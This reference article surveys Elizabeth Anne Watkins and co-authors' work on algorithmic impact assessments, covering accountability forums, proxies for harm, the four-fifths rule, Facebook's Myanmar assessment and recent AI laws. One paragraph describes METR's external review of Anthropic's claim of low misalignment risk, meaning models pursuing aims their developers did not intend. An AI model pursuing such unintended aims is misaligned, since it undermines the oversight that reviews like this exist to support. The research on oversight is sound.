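# Elizabeth Anne Watkins on algorithmic impact assessments and the accountability of AI systems

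## Who Watkins is and what impact assessments are for

Elizabeth Anne Watkins is a social scientist who studies how organisations govern artificial intelligence and how workers experience it. In 2021 she and four colleagues published three works on algorithmic impact assessments (AIAs), which are documented processes that describe an algorithmic system, estimate its effects and assign responsibility for them. They argued that an AIA protects people only if its measures closely reflect the harms people suffer and a body outside the company can demand changes. Watkins has also done her own fieldwork among ride-hail drivers who must pass face checks to work and, at the chipmaker Intel, has studied people who work alongside AI.

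### Career and co-authors

Watkins came to the subject indirectly. She studied video art at the University of California, Irvine, took a master's degree at MIT and began a doctorate at Columbia, where her adviser sent her to interview for a project on journalists' security and privacy habits. On an MIT Sloan Management Review podcast, she recalled trying the encryption program PGP the night before the interview and not understanding it. She told the project's leader, Susan McGregor, that the job was not for her. McGregor thought the failure made her perfect for it, because the project was about why people struggle with security tools at work. The two went on to study the reporters behind the Panama Papers, who handled terabytes of data from all over the world without a breach. Watkins attributes much of that to uniform rules and a shared sense of mission. Around the same time she began to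 follow facial recognition, and her 2021 Columbia dissertation is about its use in managing workers.

Watkins then held a postdoctoral fellowship at Princeton, jointly with the Center for Information Technology Policy and the university's Human-Computer Interaction group. She also became an affiliate of Data & Society, a New York research institute that studies the social effects of data and automation. According to her Data & Society profile, she has advised the New York mayor's office, the White House science office, the Canadian Parliament and the UN on AI policy.

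Watkins joined Intel Labs, apparently in August 2022, as a research scientist in the social science of AI. Intel's profile also lists her as a member of the company's Responsible AI Advisory Council, an internal body that reviews AI projects. Her current position is less certain. *What's so Human about Human-AI Collaboration, Anyway?*, a March 2025 paper by Watkins, Moss and colleagues, places her at Intel Labs. But the reviewer list for the 2026 conference of FAccT, the main academic meeting on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, gives her affiliation as Apple, with no job title.

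Watkins wrote three works on impact assessment in 2021 with Emanuel Moss, Jacob Metcalf, Ranjit Singh and Madeleine Clare Elish. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* appeared at FAccT in March, and Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability*, the longest of the three, came out in June. The third, *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, was a paper for a conference on AI, ethics and society. The computer-science bibliography dblp lists Watkins as its first author. She is listed third on the FAccT paper, after Metcalf and Moss, but a note on its first page states that all five contributed equally. She therefore shares credit for the ideas about assessment and had more than a minor part in them. She is the sole author of her dissertation and the main studies of drivers.

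### How an impact assessment works

Governments used impact assessments for decades before anyone proposed them for software. When somebody wants to build a road, a pipeline or a block of flats, an assessor describes the project, usually before work starts, and estimates how things would stand with and without it. The assessor treats the difference as the project's impact, and somebody then has to answer for it. Assigning this responsibility distinguishes an assessment from research, and Data & Society included it in the definition along with describing the project and estimating its impact.

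The comparison is hard because nobody can observe the world in which the project never happened. An environmental assessor can measure the pollutants in a river today, but must use modelling and judgement to estimate what the river would contain in ten years without the factory upstream. Metcalf and colleagues call the exercise "as much a thought experiment as an empirical endeavor".

Their Data & Society report describes a case from Menlo Park, California, where the city council had to decide in 2016 whether to permit a mixed-use development near the centre of town. Councillors wanted to know if the city could afford it. A new development brings in property and sales taxes, but it also needs police and fire cover, adds children to the schools and may require infrastructure that the developer will not fully pay for. If the costs exceeded the revenue, the city might have to borrow to maintain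 its existing services.

The council chose to commission the study, as many other municipalities had done. City planners hired a private consultancy, BAE Urban Economics, which reviewed Menlo Park's past accounts and looked at how the finances of similar cities had changed after similar projects. It then calculated the city's likely costs and revenues with and without the development. The city published the report on its website, and the council had it available when making its decision.

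BAE expressed every effect in a single measure, the city's budget. This was appealing because a councillor cannot easily weigh a crowded classroom against a safer street or a new job, but can compare what each would cost. However, if a classroom gets more crowded at no extra expense, that effect doesn't appear in the budget. If the council chose wrongly, residents' only remedy was to vote against the councillors at the next election. The process gave them no claim on the developer.

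### Actor and forum

Metcalf and four colleagues borrow their account of who answers to whom from Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. In a 2007 article, Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between two parties. One of them, the actor, must explain what it did and defend it. The other, the forum, can question the actor and judge its answers, and the actor may suffer consequences as a result. Metcalf and colleagues identify five parts in this definition: the actor, the forum, the structured relationship between the two, the content and criteria of the account, and the resulting consequences.

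In Menlo Park, the developer was the actor and the city council was the forum. The permit procedure connected them, the budget forecast supplied the content, and the consequence was that the council could say no. BAE was the assessor, a role separate from both. Its forecast mattered because the council was going to read it and had the power to refuse. If the developer had commissioned the same forecast for its own use, nobody would have had to answer for it.

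The authors compared five established kinds of assessment:

- Environmental: specialists estimate what a building project would do to water, soil, wildlife, archaeological sites, traffic and human health, for an agency that decides on permits.
- Fiscal: analysts estimate what a development would add to a local government's budget and what it would take out.
- Human rights: a company or agency commissions a report, usually from an outside firm, on how its operations affect the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.
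- Privacy: an agency or company catalogues the personal information it manages and checks its handling of it against law and policy.
- Data protection: an organisation that processes personal data in ways likely to put people at high risk sets out those risks and how it will address them, as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires.

Environmental impact assessment is the oldest legal model discussed here and the one the authors return to most often. In the United States it is based on the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 (the 2021 works misname it the "Environmental Protection Act"). Lawsuits, later statutes and scholarship have since widened the list of effects that assessors consider, which can now include how fairly past environmental damage has been distributed among communities.

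Other kinds include health, biodiversity and racial equity assessments. Data & Society says it chose the five because their subject matter resembled algorithmic harms and because the institutions that use them would probably be involved in AIAs too. It read histories, statutes and sample reports, and drew out ten components that every kind shares. This is a good way to learn how institutions put an assessment together, but the comparison includes no measure of outcomes, so it is little help in learning which assessments reduced harm and is not evidence that impact assessment works.

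The position of the forum varies widely between types of assessment. In environmental assessment, the developer and the regulator are separate. In human rights assessment, the company that commissions the report also decides which findings to act on, so it is both actor and forum. Defenders of the practice reply that the public is a second forum, which can punish a company through censure or boycott. US federal agencies also judge whether their own privacy assessments are adequate, although they may still face penalties under other laws for a breach.

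### Why algorithms

By the time the five authors wrote, organisations were using algorithms to judge loan applications, administer social services, inform parole and sentencing decisions, set prices and check identities. Regulation lagged behind, and a common explanation was that legislators did not understand the technology. *Assembling Accountability, from the Ground Up* (Moss, Singh and colleagues, 2021), an essay by four of the five, including Watkins, starts with the best-known example, Senator Orrin Hatch asking Mark Zuckerberg how Facebook makes money. The four grant that the criticism may be fair, but point out that members of Congress legislated on the environment without first mastering the chemistry of coal ash or of lead in soil. Congress instead required somebody to find out, and gave scientists who understood the chemistry a part in the decision. An impact assessment lets a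 legislature do this without writing the science into the statute, where it would soon go out of date.

Another reason was that engineers' own tests miss some effects. Police who rely on a wrong match from a facial recognition system may arrest an innocent person, and an accuracy test can give some warning of that. But the same system may also keep people away from a protest, even if it identifies everyone correctly, and no accuracy test will detect this. To find such effects, an assessor has to ask people other than engineers, such as community advocates and labour organisers.

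The legal scholar Andrew Selbst was among the first to propose impact assessments for algorithms. In *Disparate Impact in Big Data Policing* (2017), he argued that police departments should have to prepare "algorithmic impact statements", modeled on environmental impact statements, before they adopt predictive software. In 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research group then at New York University, proposed a framework for public agencies in general. Agencies would assess their own systems, give outside researchers a way to examine them, and let the public comment and object.

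By mid-2021, governments had begun writing rules for AI systems. Moss and colleagues describe a Canadian rule under which developers assess their own systems and officials use the results when buying software, a draft European regulation for "high-risk" systems, and an American bill that would require algorithmic impact assessments without specifying what they consist of.

The environmental analogy has limits, some of which the essay points out. The harms of algorithmic systems fall unevenly, often appear only after a system has become part of daily life, and may be visible only in the aggregate. BAE could look up what had happened to the budgets of comparable towns. Someone assessing a new kind of hiring software before its release may have no comparable case, so estimating what would happen without the system is much closer to guesswork. This is a stronger objection to relying on a single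 assessment before launch than to assessment in general, since an assessor can also return once the system is running.

### When the actor is a crowd

Bovens's definition assumes one party that can give an account of what it did, but with software there is often no such party. One company may train a model, another may build it into a product, a public agency may buy the product, and a caseworker may act on its output. In a 2020 review of the literature on algorithmic accountability, Maranke Wieringa adapted the definition to this situation. In Wieringa's version the account is "networked", meaning that decision makers, developers and users each have to explain and justify their own part through the successive stages of the system's life. Different forums, formal or informal, may question them. The account may cover one component (which Wieringa calls modular) or the entire system (integral),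 and one or several of the actors may face consequences.

Wieringa's version allows for forums both inside and outside the organisation. The 2021 Data & Society team is stricter. It argues that voluntary audits and transparency commitments have important effects but do not amount to accountability, because the people who judge the system are the people who already make the decisions about it. On this view, even excellent technical measurement does not make a company accountable without an external forum.

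Internal review still has advantages. Colleagues can see a design while it is easy to change, and they have access that outsiders rarely get. Watkins has since worked in such an arrangement. She told MIT Sloan Management Review that development teams at Intel submit an "ethical impact assessment" to the Responsible AI council, which includes engineers, lawyers, policy staff and social scientists, and she spoke warmly of the conversations that result. By the standard of the 2021 works, though, Intel is both actor and forum. Its review may well improve a product, but it gives the people affected by that product no one to appeal to if the company disregards the review.

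Moss and colleagues accept that some self-assessment is inevitable, particularly where a law requires assessment before release and companies have legitimate trade secrets to protect. They worry more about a company choosing what to measure than about it measuring its own system.

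## Why an impact is not the same as a harm

Metcalf and colleagues wrote their FAccT paper about the gap between harms and impacts. They use "harm" for an adverse consequence that people experience, and "impact" for a measure that institutions agree to use as a stand-in for it. In Menlo Park, for example, BAE measured the city's budget, but the harm to residents would have been crowded classrooms.

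### From harms to measures

Watkins and her co-authors argue that harm depends on circumstances. If a hiring tool wrongly rejects two applicants, one may find another job within a week while the other loses a flat. An institution that handles thousands of such cases cannot act on each person's circumstances, so it applies a standard measure to everyone. That measure is at best a proxy for harm because it leaves those circumstances out.

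Several proxies are usually available, and the choice depends on who has to answer to whom. A council that answers to taxpayers will ask about the budget, while an employer that fears a discrimination suit will ask about selection rates. The choice of proxy also shapes accountability. Once a regulator and a factory agree to count pollutants in a river, the factory has something definite to answer for. Metcalf and colleagues therefore hold that people settle what counts as an impact at the same time as they settle who is responsible for it. They call this co-construction, a term from the social study of science.

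The impact an assessment measures can be several steps removed from the harm. An environmental assessment records a toxin in groundwater as the impact, but the harm is a child's difficulty at school. Connecting the two takes a chemist who can trace the toxin through the water, a clinician who knows what it does to the body, and a developmental psychologist who knows how exposed children learn.

Watkins and her co-authors state that they do not use "constructed" to mean the opposite of "real". Limits on lead exposure are an example. Lead damages children whatever any committee thinks, but a committee still has to decide how much exposure to permit. Regulators once permitted levels that later research linked to cognitive and behavioural problems. People had constructed the limit and got it wrong, which would not have been possible if they were simply inventing it.

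The premise that institutions cannot act on a single story is too strong, since courts sometimes award damages after hearing one injured person. But the argument needs only the weaker claim that institutions have to standardise when they compare many cases or set rules for future ones. If the paper is right about co-construction, engineers cannot close the gap between impacts and harms just by inventing a better metric. A new metric may make someone newly responsible, giving them a reason to resist it.

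### A hiring tool and the four-fifths guideline

Suppose a hiring tool screens 100 applicants from each of two groups and selects 30 from group A and 50 from group B. Group A's selection rate is then 0.6 times group B's. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) discusses a US employment guideline under which federal agencies generally regarded a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of disparate impact. A practice has a disparate impact if it disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. The tool would have to select 40 people from group A to reach the threshold.

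The ratio detects a gap in outcomes and is easy to compute and explain. But an employer can easily satisfy it without helping anyone. If the employer cut group B's selections from 50 to 37, the ratio would rise to 0.81 and nobody in group A would be better off. The ratio also doesn't account for the number of applicants. If the tool had selected three out of ten from group A and five out of ten from group B, the ratio would still be 0.6, although a gap like that often arises by chance. With 100 applicants in each group, it would arise by chance less than once in a hundred times.

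The employer's choice of which outcome to count affects the result too. A tool that selects 3% of one group and 5% of the other also has a selection ratio of 0.6, but it rejects 97% and 95%, which are almost equal. Watkins and colleagues show formally that swapping selections for rejections gives a different metric, so somebody has to decide which outcome matters.

They mainly complain that computer scientists mistook the four-fifths ratio for the law. A US court has to choose a population for comparison, and the choice is often disputed. For firefighters in Brooklyn, it might be the residents of Brooklyn or of all New York City. The court then gives more weight to tests of statistical significance than to the ratio. Even if the gap is significant, the employer can argue that the practice serves a business need, and may have to show that no less discriminatory method would meet that need.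 A ratio below 0.8 is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact.

The shortcut spread through software that developers use to test their models for bias. The toolkit Aequitas applied the four-fifths threshold to false positive rates as well, and according to its documentation, a model within the range would "pass" the audit. Watkins and colleagues counted at least 600,000 downloads across the toolkits they surveyed, but this total overstates the reach of the error because more than half were of Microsoft's Fairlearn, which they praise for suggesting no threshold. Even so, they found a data scientist who looked for a threshold in Fairlearn, found none and took the 80% figure from IBM's toolkit instead.

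Even a correct legal finding would cover only part of the harm. It would leave out what a rejected applicant lived on for the next six months, who never saw the advertisement, and how the employer treats the people it hires. Metcalf and colleagues add that US research on algorithmic fairness has focused on the groups that employment law protects, and that many algorithmic harms are not discrimination.

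Metcalf and colleagues extend the point to computer security and AI safety. Researchers in these fields measure a system's internal performance, such as its error rates, its resistance to a simulated attack or how easily people can interpret its workings. Metcalf and colleagues consider such measures essential but too narrow for an assessor to "start and end" with.

### Facebook in Myanmar

In 2018 Facebook commissioned BSR, a nonprofit consultancy, to assess how its business affected human rights in Myanmar. By then about 650,000 Rohingya, members of a mostly Muslim minority, had fled to Bangladesh, and UN investigators had described how people used Facebook to spread hatred against them. BSR reports in its *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) that it directly consulted "around 60" people and organisations during two visits to the country. They included human rights defenders and local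 charities, but also government representatives and foreign companies, so the figure is not a count of victims.

Metcalf and colleagues object that the assessment left out the refugee crisis that had prompted it. The text supports their objection. It never uses the word "refugee", and it uses "genocide" twice, once about Facebook's ban on military officials and once about helping victims find out about remedies. But they give BSR too little credit elsewhere. BSR wrote that people were using Facebook to incite violence, mentioned anti-Rohingya content and warned that lives were at risk. It also said it was not conducting a fact-finding mission and referred readers to the UN's work.

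Its tables are better evidence for the argument. They list dangers such as hate speech that "may be posted" and that Facebook may fail to remove. BSR notes elsewhere that many of these dangers had already occurred, but the entries describe failures of moderation, not what happened to anyone as a result.

BSR also had to say how closely Facebook was connected to each danger. Under the UN's principles for business, a company that causes or contributes to an abuse should help remedy it, but a company that is only "linked" to an abuse through its products need not provide the remedy itself. BSR classed Facebook as linked to the security risks because users had written the posts. This is defensible, but BSR also wrote that an algorithm ranks the stories each person sees. Someone who thought the ranking helped hatred spread could have argued that Facebook contributed. The choice of category therefore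 affected what Facebook owed victims, and I know of no clearer case of co-construction in these works.

Facebook's own figures had a similar weakness. Of the content it took down as hate speech in Myanmar between April and June 2018, the company reported that it had found 52% itself, compared with 13% at the end of 2017. The percentage covers only posts that Facebook removed. It doesn't measure how many stayed up, how many people read them or what those readers did next.

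Metcalf and colleagues partly credit the assessment for Facebook's removal of military accounts. BSR's account makes that doubtful, because the August removals came before BSR had finished its work, and BSR does not claim to have caused them. Opinio Juris' legal commentary *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) concluded that BSR had sidestepped the difficult issues the UN investigators had raised.

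### The Allegheny child-welfare score

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a risk score to help staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The score draws on public records about mental health, criminal justice, education and earlier contact with the child-welfare office, sometimes across several generations of a family. It predicts whether somebody will refer the child again if staff don't investigate, and whether the authorities will remove the child from home if staff do investigate.

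Neither event is itself abuse, an objection Metcalf and colleagues take from the political scientist Virginia Eubanks, who pointed out that the score can miss a child whose suffering is never reported to an agency. The score can also repeat an agency's bias. If two families treat their children identically but one has neighbours who often call the hotline, that family will have the longer record and may get a higher score. The higher score makes another investigation more likely, which adds to the record.

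A statistical model needs a recorded outcome to predict, and the county's files contain referrals and removals but not unreported abuse. That made a proxy hard to avoid, but the one the county chose may still be inaccurate, and checking it requires evidence from outside the county's files.

Specialists have conducted technical, ethical and social-scientific audits of the system. These audits address different questions, so a system could do well on one and badly on another. An impact assessment might have brought the findings before a single body with the power to act on them, but no law required the county to conduct one.

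### The assessor's regress

If every measure is a proxy, somebody has to check it against the harms. Metcalf and colleagues present the difficulty as a circular conversation. In rough paraphrase, we detect a system's harms by conducting an assessment, and we judge the assessment adequate if it detects those harms, which again requires an assessment.

They named this the assessor's regress after a similar circle that the sociologist Harry Collins found in scientific disputes. Scientists trust a result if a sound instrument produced it, but may judge the instrument sound because it produces the right results.

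Watkins and her co-authors propose that experts and affected people reach consensus before a forum that both sides accept as legitimate. No party can do this alone. A regulator lacks close knowledge of the communities involved, a company can define success to suit itself, and outside auditors rarely see the design documents and cannot order changes. Watkins and her co-authors would also include ethnographers, behavioural scientists and the affected communities, and they say organisations should pay those communities for their expertise.

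The problem is less circular than the conversation suggests, because people do find harms without an impact assessment. In the Gender Shades project, outside researchers tested commercial facial analysis systems and found that they performed worst on women with dark skin. A follow-up study found significantly less bias in those systems than in others the project had not tested. An assessment that missed such a problem would have been demonstrably inadequate. But nobody can demonstrate that an assessment has found every harm, as Metcalf and colleagues accept.

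Consensus cannot show that a list of harms is complete either, because a panel of experts and residents may agree on a list and still overlook a harm, just as regulators misjudged lead. Seeking consensus is still valuable because it lets the panel decide when to stop looking and gives the people with the most to lose a say in that decision. But evidence gathered after launch is a better test of whether the panel stopped too soon.

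The parties may also never agree, and the paper offers no voting rule, deadline or burden of proof for that case. It holds that a regulator cannot simply dictate what an assessment should include, but it also calls for a forum that can order changes. If the forum rules over somebody's objection, it settles the dispute by authority rather than consensus. If it waits, the delay helps the owner when the system is already in use, and the objectors when the owner needs permission to launch. Environmental law handles such disputes by letting an agency decide and allowing opponents to sue.

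Selbst argues in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* that assessments rely on expertise and information that only a system's creators have, so companies will inevitably have some discretion and regulators will need their cooperation. Even if residents sat on a panel as equals, they could still be agreeing about facts that the company had chosen to disclose. Their consensus would be weak unless the forum could also demand documents.

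### Six observations

Two months after the FAccT paper, the same team turned from the theory of impacts to what can go wrong in practice. Watkins, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, make six observations:

- It is not obvious what counts as an impact.
- Different impacts come into view depending on when the assessment takes place.
- Public participation is not the same as accountability to the public.
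- Impact assessments shape how institutions operate and deal with one another.
- Assessing impacts does not necessarily mean addressing harms.
- Impact assessments ask how the world might be otherwise.

An assessor who works before launch can still change the design, but has to rely on laboratory tests and experience with similar systems. After launch, an assessor can interview people and observe what happened, though some of the damage may be irreversible. A system's uses can also change after launch. Lenders developed credit scores for debt, but landlords and insurers later adopted them for rental applications and premiums. An assessor looking at the original product would have had no reason to interview tenants.

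Christian Sandvig, who researches algorithms, made a similar objection before a Canadian parliamentary committee. According to the record on openparliament.ca, he divided the harms of algorithms into foreseeable and unforeseeable ones and feared that the unforeseeable group was "quite large". Watkins and colleagues regard early and late assessments as complementary, partly because anyone who later investigates a problem needs a record of the original design choices. Even two assessments seem too few when software is updated frequently.

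Participation can improve a decision, and public comments have changed what agencies do. But an organisation may invite only the groups with enough influence to cause it problems, or hold a consultation mainly to look caring. Opponents can flood a comment process to discredit it. People who describe their vulnerabilities may also inform those who would exploit them.

Myanmar is a good example of participation without accountability. Local organisations raised concerns with Facebook for six years from 2012, but had no way to compel a response. Some also helped to report dangerous posts. "At times it feels as if Facebook has outsourced the job to us," one interviewee told BSR.

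An assessment produces information, and somebody else has to act on it. Watkins and her co-authors accept that a rigorous assessment will probably find harms that go unremedied, because most projects involve trade-offs. They worry about how institutions make those trade-offs. Suppose a hiring tool saves an hour for each of 100,000 applicants but keeps 20 qualified people out of work for a year. The tool saves 100,000 hours and causes the loss of about 40,000 working hours, so it shows a net benefit even though the 20 people get nothing. Environmental assessors have used similar reasoning to accept pollution near minority communities for the sake of wider benefits.

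BSR wrote that carrying out its recommendations was "far more important than the assessment itself", but it could not require Facebook to do so. In its published response, Facebook (2018) said that it was preserving data from the accounts it had removed and would give information to the authorities investigating abuses in Myanmar. BSR had recommended this kind of cooperation, but the assessment gave nobody the power to enforce it.

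## What an assessment needs before it can hold anyone to account

BSR could only recommend that Facebook make changes. *Assembling Accountability*, a June 2021 Data & Society report by Watkins and four co-authors, sets out what an assessment would need for someone outside the company to insist on such changes.

### The ten components

The authors found ten components in all five older kinds of assessment, and call them constitutive. A gas project in Wyoming shows how they fit together. In 2014 Anadarko Petroleum wanted to drill dozens of wells across 1,840 acres of federal land, so environmental law required an assessment before the Bureau of Land Management could issue a permit. Anadarko hired consultants, who recorded the state of the air, soil and water, the vulnerable species and any historic remains. They graded the likely damage, suggested ways to reduce it, and compared the plan with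 a smaller one and with no drilling at all. The bureau published the result, took comments from anyone who sent them, and granted the permit. (Data & Society calls the document an environmental impact statement, but the file it cites is titled an environmental assessment, which is a shorter review under the same law.)

| Component | What it is | One way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Source of legitimacy | The law or accepted norm behind the process | Vague wording lets companies go on regulating themselves |
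| Actor and forum | Who must explain, and who judges | Both sit in the same organisation |
| Catalysing event | What triggers an assessment | Companies rearrange their work to fit an exemption |
| Time frame | Whether assessors work before launch, after it or both | They start before developers have settled the design |
| Public access | Who can read the findings and evidence | Trade secrecy hides too much |
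| Public consultation | How affected people contribute | Officials hold a hearing because they must, and change nothing |
| Method | How assessors gather and combine evidence | Developers fill in a checklist without studying real use |
| Assessors | Who does the work | They soften findings to stay on good terms with the industry |
| Impacts | What assessors measure | A common metric leaves out harms that do not fit it |
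| Harms and redress | What happens for people who suffer harm | People with an unlisted harm have nowhere to report it |

*Assembling Accountability* deliberately recommends no single arrangement of these components because, according to Data & Society, governing bodies, systems and affected communities differ too much for one model to work everywhere. Since impacts and accountability are co-constructed, Watkins and her co-authors also think people can't settle the list of impacts until they know who will answer for them.

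This is reasonable, but it gives legislators little guidance. The report describes 29 ways an assessment can fail but doesn't rank them, and probably no real assessment avoids them all. The three that concern the forum seem the worst, because a working forum can order someone to fix the other 26.

### When nobody outside can insist

The most obvious failure is for the actor and the forum to be the same body. A company could in theory have an independent judge in-house, such as an ombudsman, but the authors still want an external forum. Google's ethical AI team, for example, lost both its leaders, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, after they examined the risks of large language models like Google's own. *A relationship and not a thing* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2022) describes the controversy as a firing, though Google disputes that it fired Gebru. Either way, the people who reviewed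 Google's work depended on Google for their jobs.

An external forum may still be unable to make the actor change anything. The power to do so usually comes from law, though strong social norms can supply some. When Germany planned a Covid contact-tracing app in 2020, an interest group published its own data protection assessment and scientists signed a critical open letter. The health authority then changed how the app would handle data. But the government needed millions of people to install the app voluntarily, which gave the public leverage that a job applicant doesn't have over an employer's software.

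Legal endogeneity is harder to see. It occurs when regulated companies in effect write the standard that courts apply to them. The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed the idea by studying how US employers responded to civil rights law. The law banned discrimination without spelling out what employers had to do, so they wrote policies and set up grievance procedures. These spread until they looked like normal good practice, and courts began to treat having them as evidence of compliance, whether or not they reduced discrimination.

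Data & Society expects the same with algorithms if a law tells companies to show compliance and lets them choose how. The forum would still exist and might be able to impose large fines, but it would be checking whether a company had met the company's own standard for an adequate assessment. Metcalf and colleagues argued in 2022 that this happens "inevitably" when only a regulator and a developer are involved. That is too strong, because drug companies run their own trials but US regulators decide what evidence a trial has to produce.

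### Harm without error

A system can harm people both when it fails and when it works exactly as specified, a problem Data & Society calls the "specification dilemma." A facial recognition error may lock a tenant out of their own building. Clearview AI's app, which searches a vast collection of photographs for a face, could help a stalker identify a stranger. Better accuracy would reduce the risk of lockouts but make the app more useful to stalkers.

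This is one reason Watkins and her co-authors don't accept an audit as a substitute for an impact assessment. An auditor compares a system with a benchmark, such as a contract, a technical standard or the developer's own description. If the benchmark is accuracy, Clearview's app could pass with an excellent score.

The authors also object to the limits auditors work under. A company's own staff (first-party auditors) can see everything, but they test the product against goals the company has set. Outsiders with no tie to the company (third-party auditors) choose their own questions but see only the system's outputs. ProPublica's journalists, for instance, had to use historical records from Broward County, Florida, to study COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Companies can respond to such audits by citing design details that the auditors could not see. A hired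 outsider (a second-party auditor) gets better access, but answers to the client and may be unable to publish the findings.

Data & Society describes a third-party audit as "a forum without an actor" and a second-party audit as "an actor without a forum". Audits can still do good. Facial analysis improved after Gender Shades, and Watkins and her co-authors expect internal audits to supply much of the evidence in any serious assessment. But the companies audited in Gender Shades chose to respond, and the auditors could not have forced them to.

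This reference, not Watkins, applies the same test to a case from October 2026. The evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, the possibility that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. METR tentatively agreed, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version. Anthropic was the actor and METR was an outside assessor with unusual access, but METR could not order Anthropic to change anything. The European Commission has some power to do so under the EU's AI Act, but METR's review was not part of a Commission procedure. The review made Anthropic's claim easier to judge but gave no one new power over the company.

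### From proposals to laws

Of the three AIAs that Data & Society examined closely, only Canada's was in use. Since 2019 Canada's Treasury Board, which oversees federal spending, has made agencies complete an online questionnaire about any automated decision system they plan to use. The questions cover, for example, whether the effects of a decision are reversible, and the answers produce a risk score. Data & Society accepts that the score can help an agency choose between vendors. But the agency answers questions about its own project and doesn't have to show how it arrived at a "yes". The Department of National Defence skipped the questionnaire for a hiring tool, arguing that the tool did not make the final decision.

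The Treasury Board has since revised the directive, in 2023 and 2025. The 2023 revision extended it to agencies' internal services, including hiring. Agencies must publish their results and tell people how to challenge a decision, but the directive gives nobody outside government a way to challenge the assessment itself. The agencies and their overseer also still belong to the same government.

The US Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019, which Congress did not pass, would have applied to private companies. Regulators could have required large firms to assess new and existing systems, but each firm would have decided whether to publish the results. Data & Society objects that this left the assessment without a forum, although its own analysis names the regulator as the forum. The better objection is that the public could not have checked the regulator's work.

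Watkins and her co-authors considered the EU's 2021 draft AI Act closer to industrial safety rules than to impact assessment. Developers of high-risk systems would document their designs and show that they conformed to the rules, but the public would have few opportunities to object. The final Act of 2024 went further. Article 27 requires certain organisations to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The requirement covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. They must identify who may be affected, what harm those people may suffer and what they will do if it occurs, then send the results to a national authority.

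In principle this is an advance, because the forum is external and the assessment has to name the people at risk. But the organisation still assesses itself, and nobody is yet carrying out these assessments under the Act. A July 2026 amendment moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Agent Liability EU, a compliance site, wrote before the amendment was adopted that Article 27's start date would move too.

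Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have made companies take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and assess the impact of high-risk systems every year. The state repealed it weeks before it was due to start, and the replacement drops both duties, the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) reports. The new law is due to start on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned in May that a legal challenge by x.AI could delay it.

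Companies must instead disclose their use of automated tools, explain decisions, correct errors and offer human review (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). The state's attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation, but affected people can't sue under the law. Correction and review may help someone a tool has wrongly rejected more than an assessment in a company's files would. But they depend on that person noticing the bad decision, and nobody now has to look for patterns across thousands of applicants, as the annual assessment was meant to do.

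New York City's Local Law 144 gives the best evidence of how companies respond to such a law. Since July 2023, employers who use certain automated hiring tools have had to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and notify applicants. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Mika Muenster and colleagues, including Metcalf, reported that investigators who searched 391 employers' websites found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

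Fewer than one employer in twenty had posted an audit, but the compliance rate is unknown. The law covers only tools that weigh heavily in a decision, and each employer judges whether its own tool qualifies. Employers need not publish their reasoning, so an outsider can't tell an employer that is breaking the law from one with nothing to report. Employers therefore largely decide what the law covers, which is a very pure form of legal endogeneity.

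The forum did little to correct this. New York's state comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city agency in charge had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

### Selbst's case for imperfect assessments

Selbst predicted in 2021 that companies would use their discretion over assessments to protect profits and avoid liability. He nevertheless concluded that a law requiring assessments could be worth passing.

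In this argument, impact assessments have two aims. The first is to make developers think about social effects while a design is still easy to change. Selbst expects this to work only in organisations that already feel some obligation to society, since the rest will do the minimum. The second is to record what developers decided and why, so that policymakers can write better rules later. This aim doesn't require full compliance, because even a half-hearted company leaves some record.

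Selbst limits the claim to situations where the effects are hard to measure, the developer has the knowledge but little reason to share it, and the public can't get it any other way. He also takes seriously the case for skipping assessments and regulating directly, especially for facial recognition. Reformers may get only one chance to pass a law, and passing a weak one could use up that chance.

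Data & Society could agree with nearly all of this, because a useful record isn't the same as accountability. Selbst and the 2021 authors disagree about whether to accept a law with a weak forum. For Selbst, it may be a worthwhile step towards better regulation, but the 2021 authors warn that it can look like accountability without reducing harm.

New York's experience supports Watkins and her co-authors on this point. Selbst's argument depends on companies producing documents, even poor ones, and most of the employers in the search had posted none. This tests one audit law, not AIAs in general, but it suggests that a regulator has to control at least who must file. Developers may also prefer not to know about a danger, since a court can hold them liable for ignoring one they knew about. A duty to investigate makes that ignorance harder to defend, but only if somebody enforces it.

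### Making the forum answer to the public

The 2021 works left open why a regulator would keep asking difficult questions. *Taking Algorithms to Courts* (2023), by Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, argues that the regulator, as the forum that judges an assessment, must itself answer to another forum. It adds the public as a third party, able to challenge the regulator in court if it accepts a poor assessment. Watkins is the last of the paper's five listed authors. The 2022 preprint marks Metcalf, Moss and Singh as equal contributors but not Watkins or Emnet Tafesse, so this work is less clearly hers than the 2021 papers.

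Watkins and her coauthors turn to US courts even though they know that people who complain about algorithms fare badly there. In one case, Black video creators sued YouTube for restricting their content, which kept minors from seeing it and cut off advertising income. The court found no evidence of intentional discrimination. The creators cited Gebru's complaint about biased filtering tools at Google, YouTube's parent company, but the court could not tell whether YouTube used the same tools, because only the company had the documents that could have settled the question.

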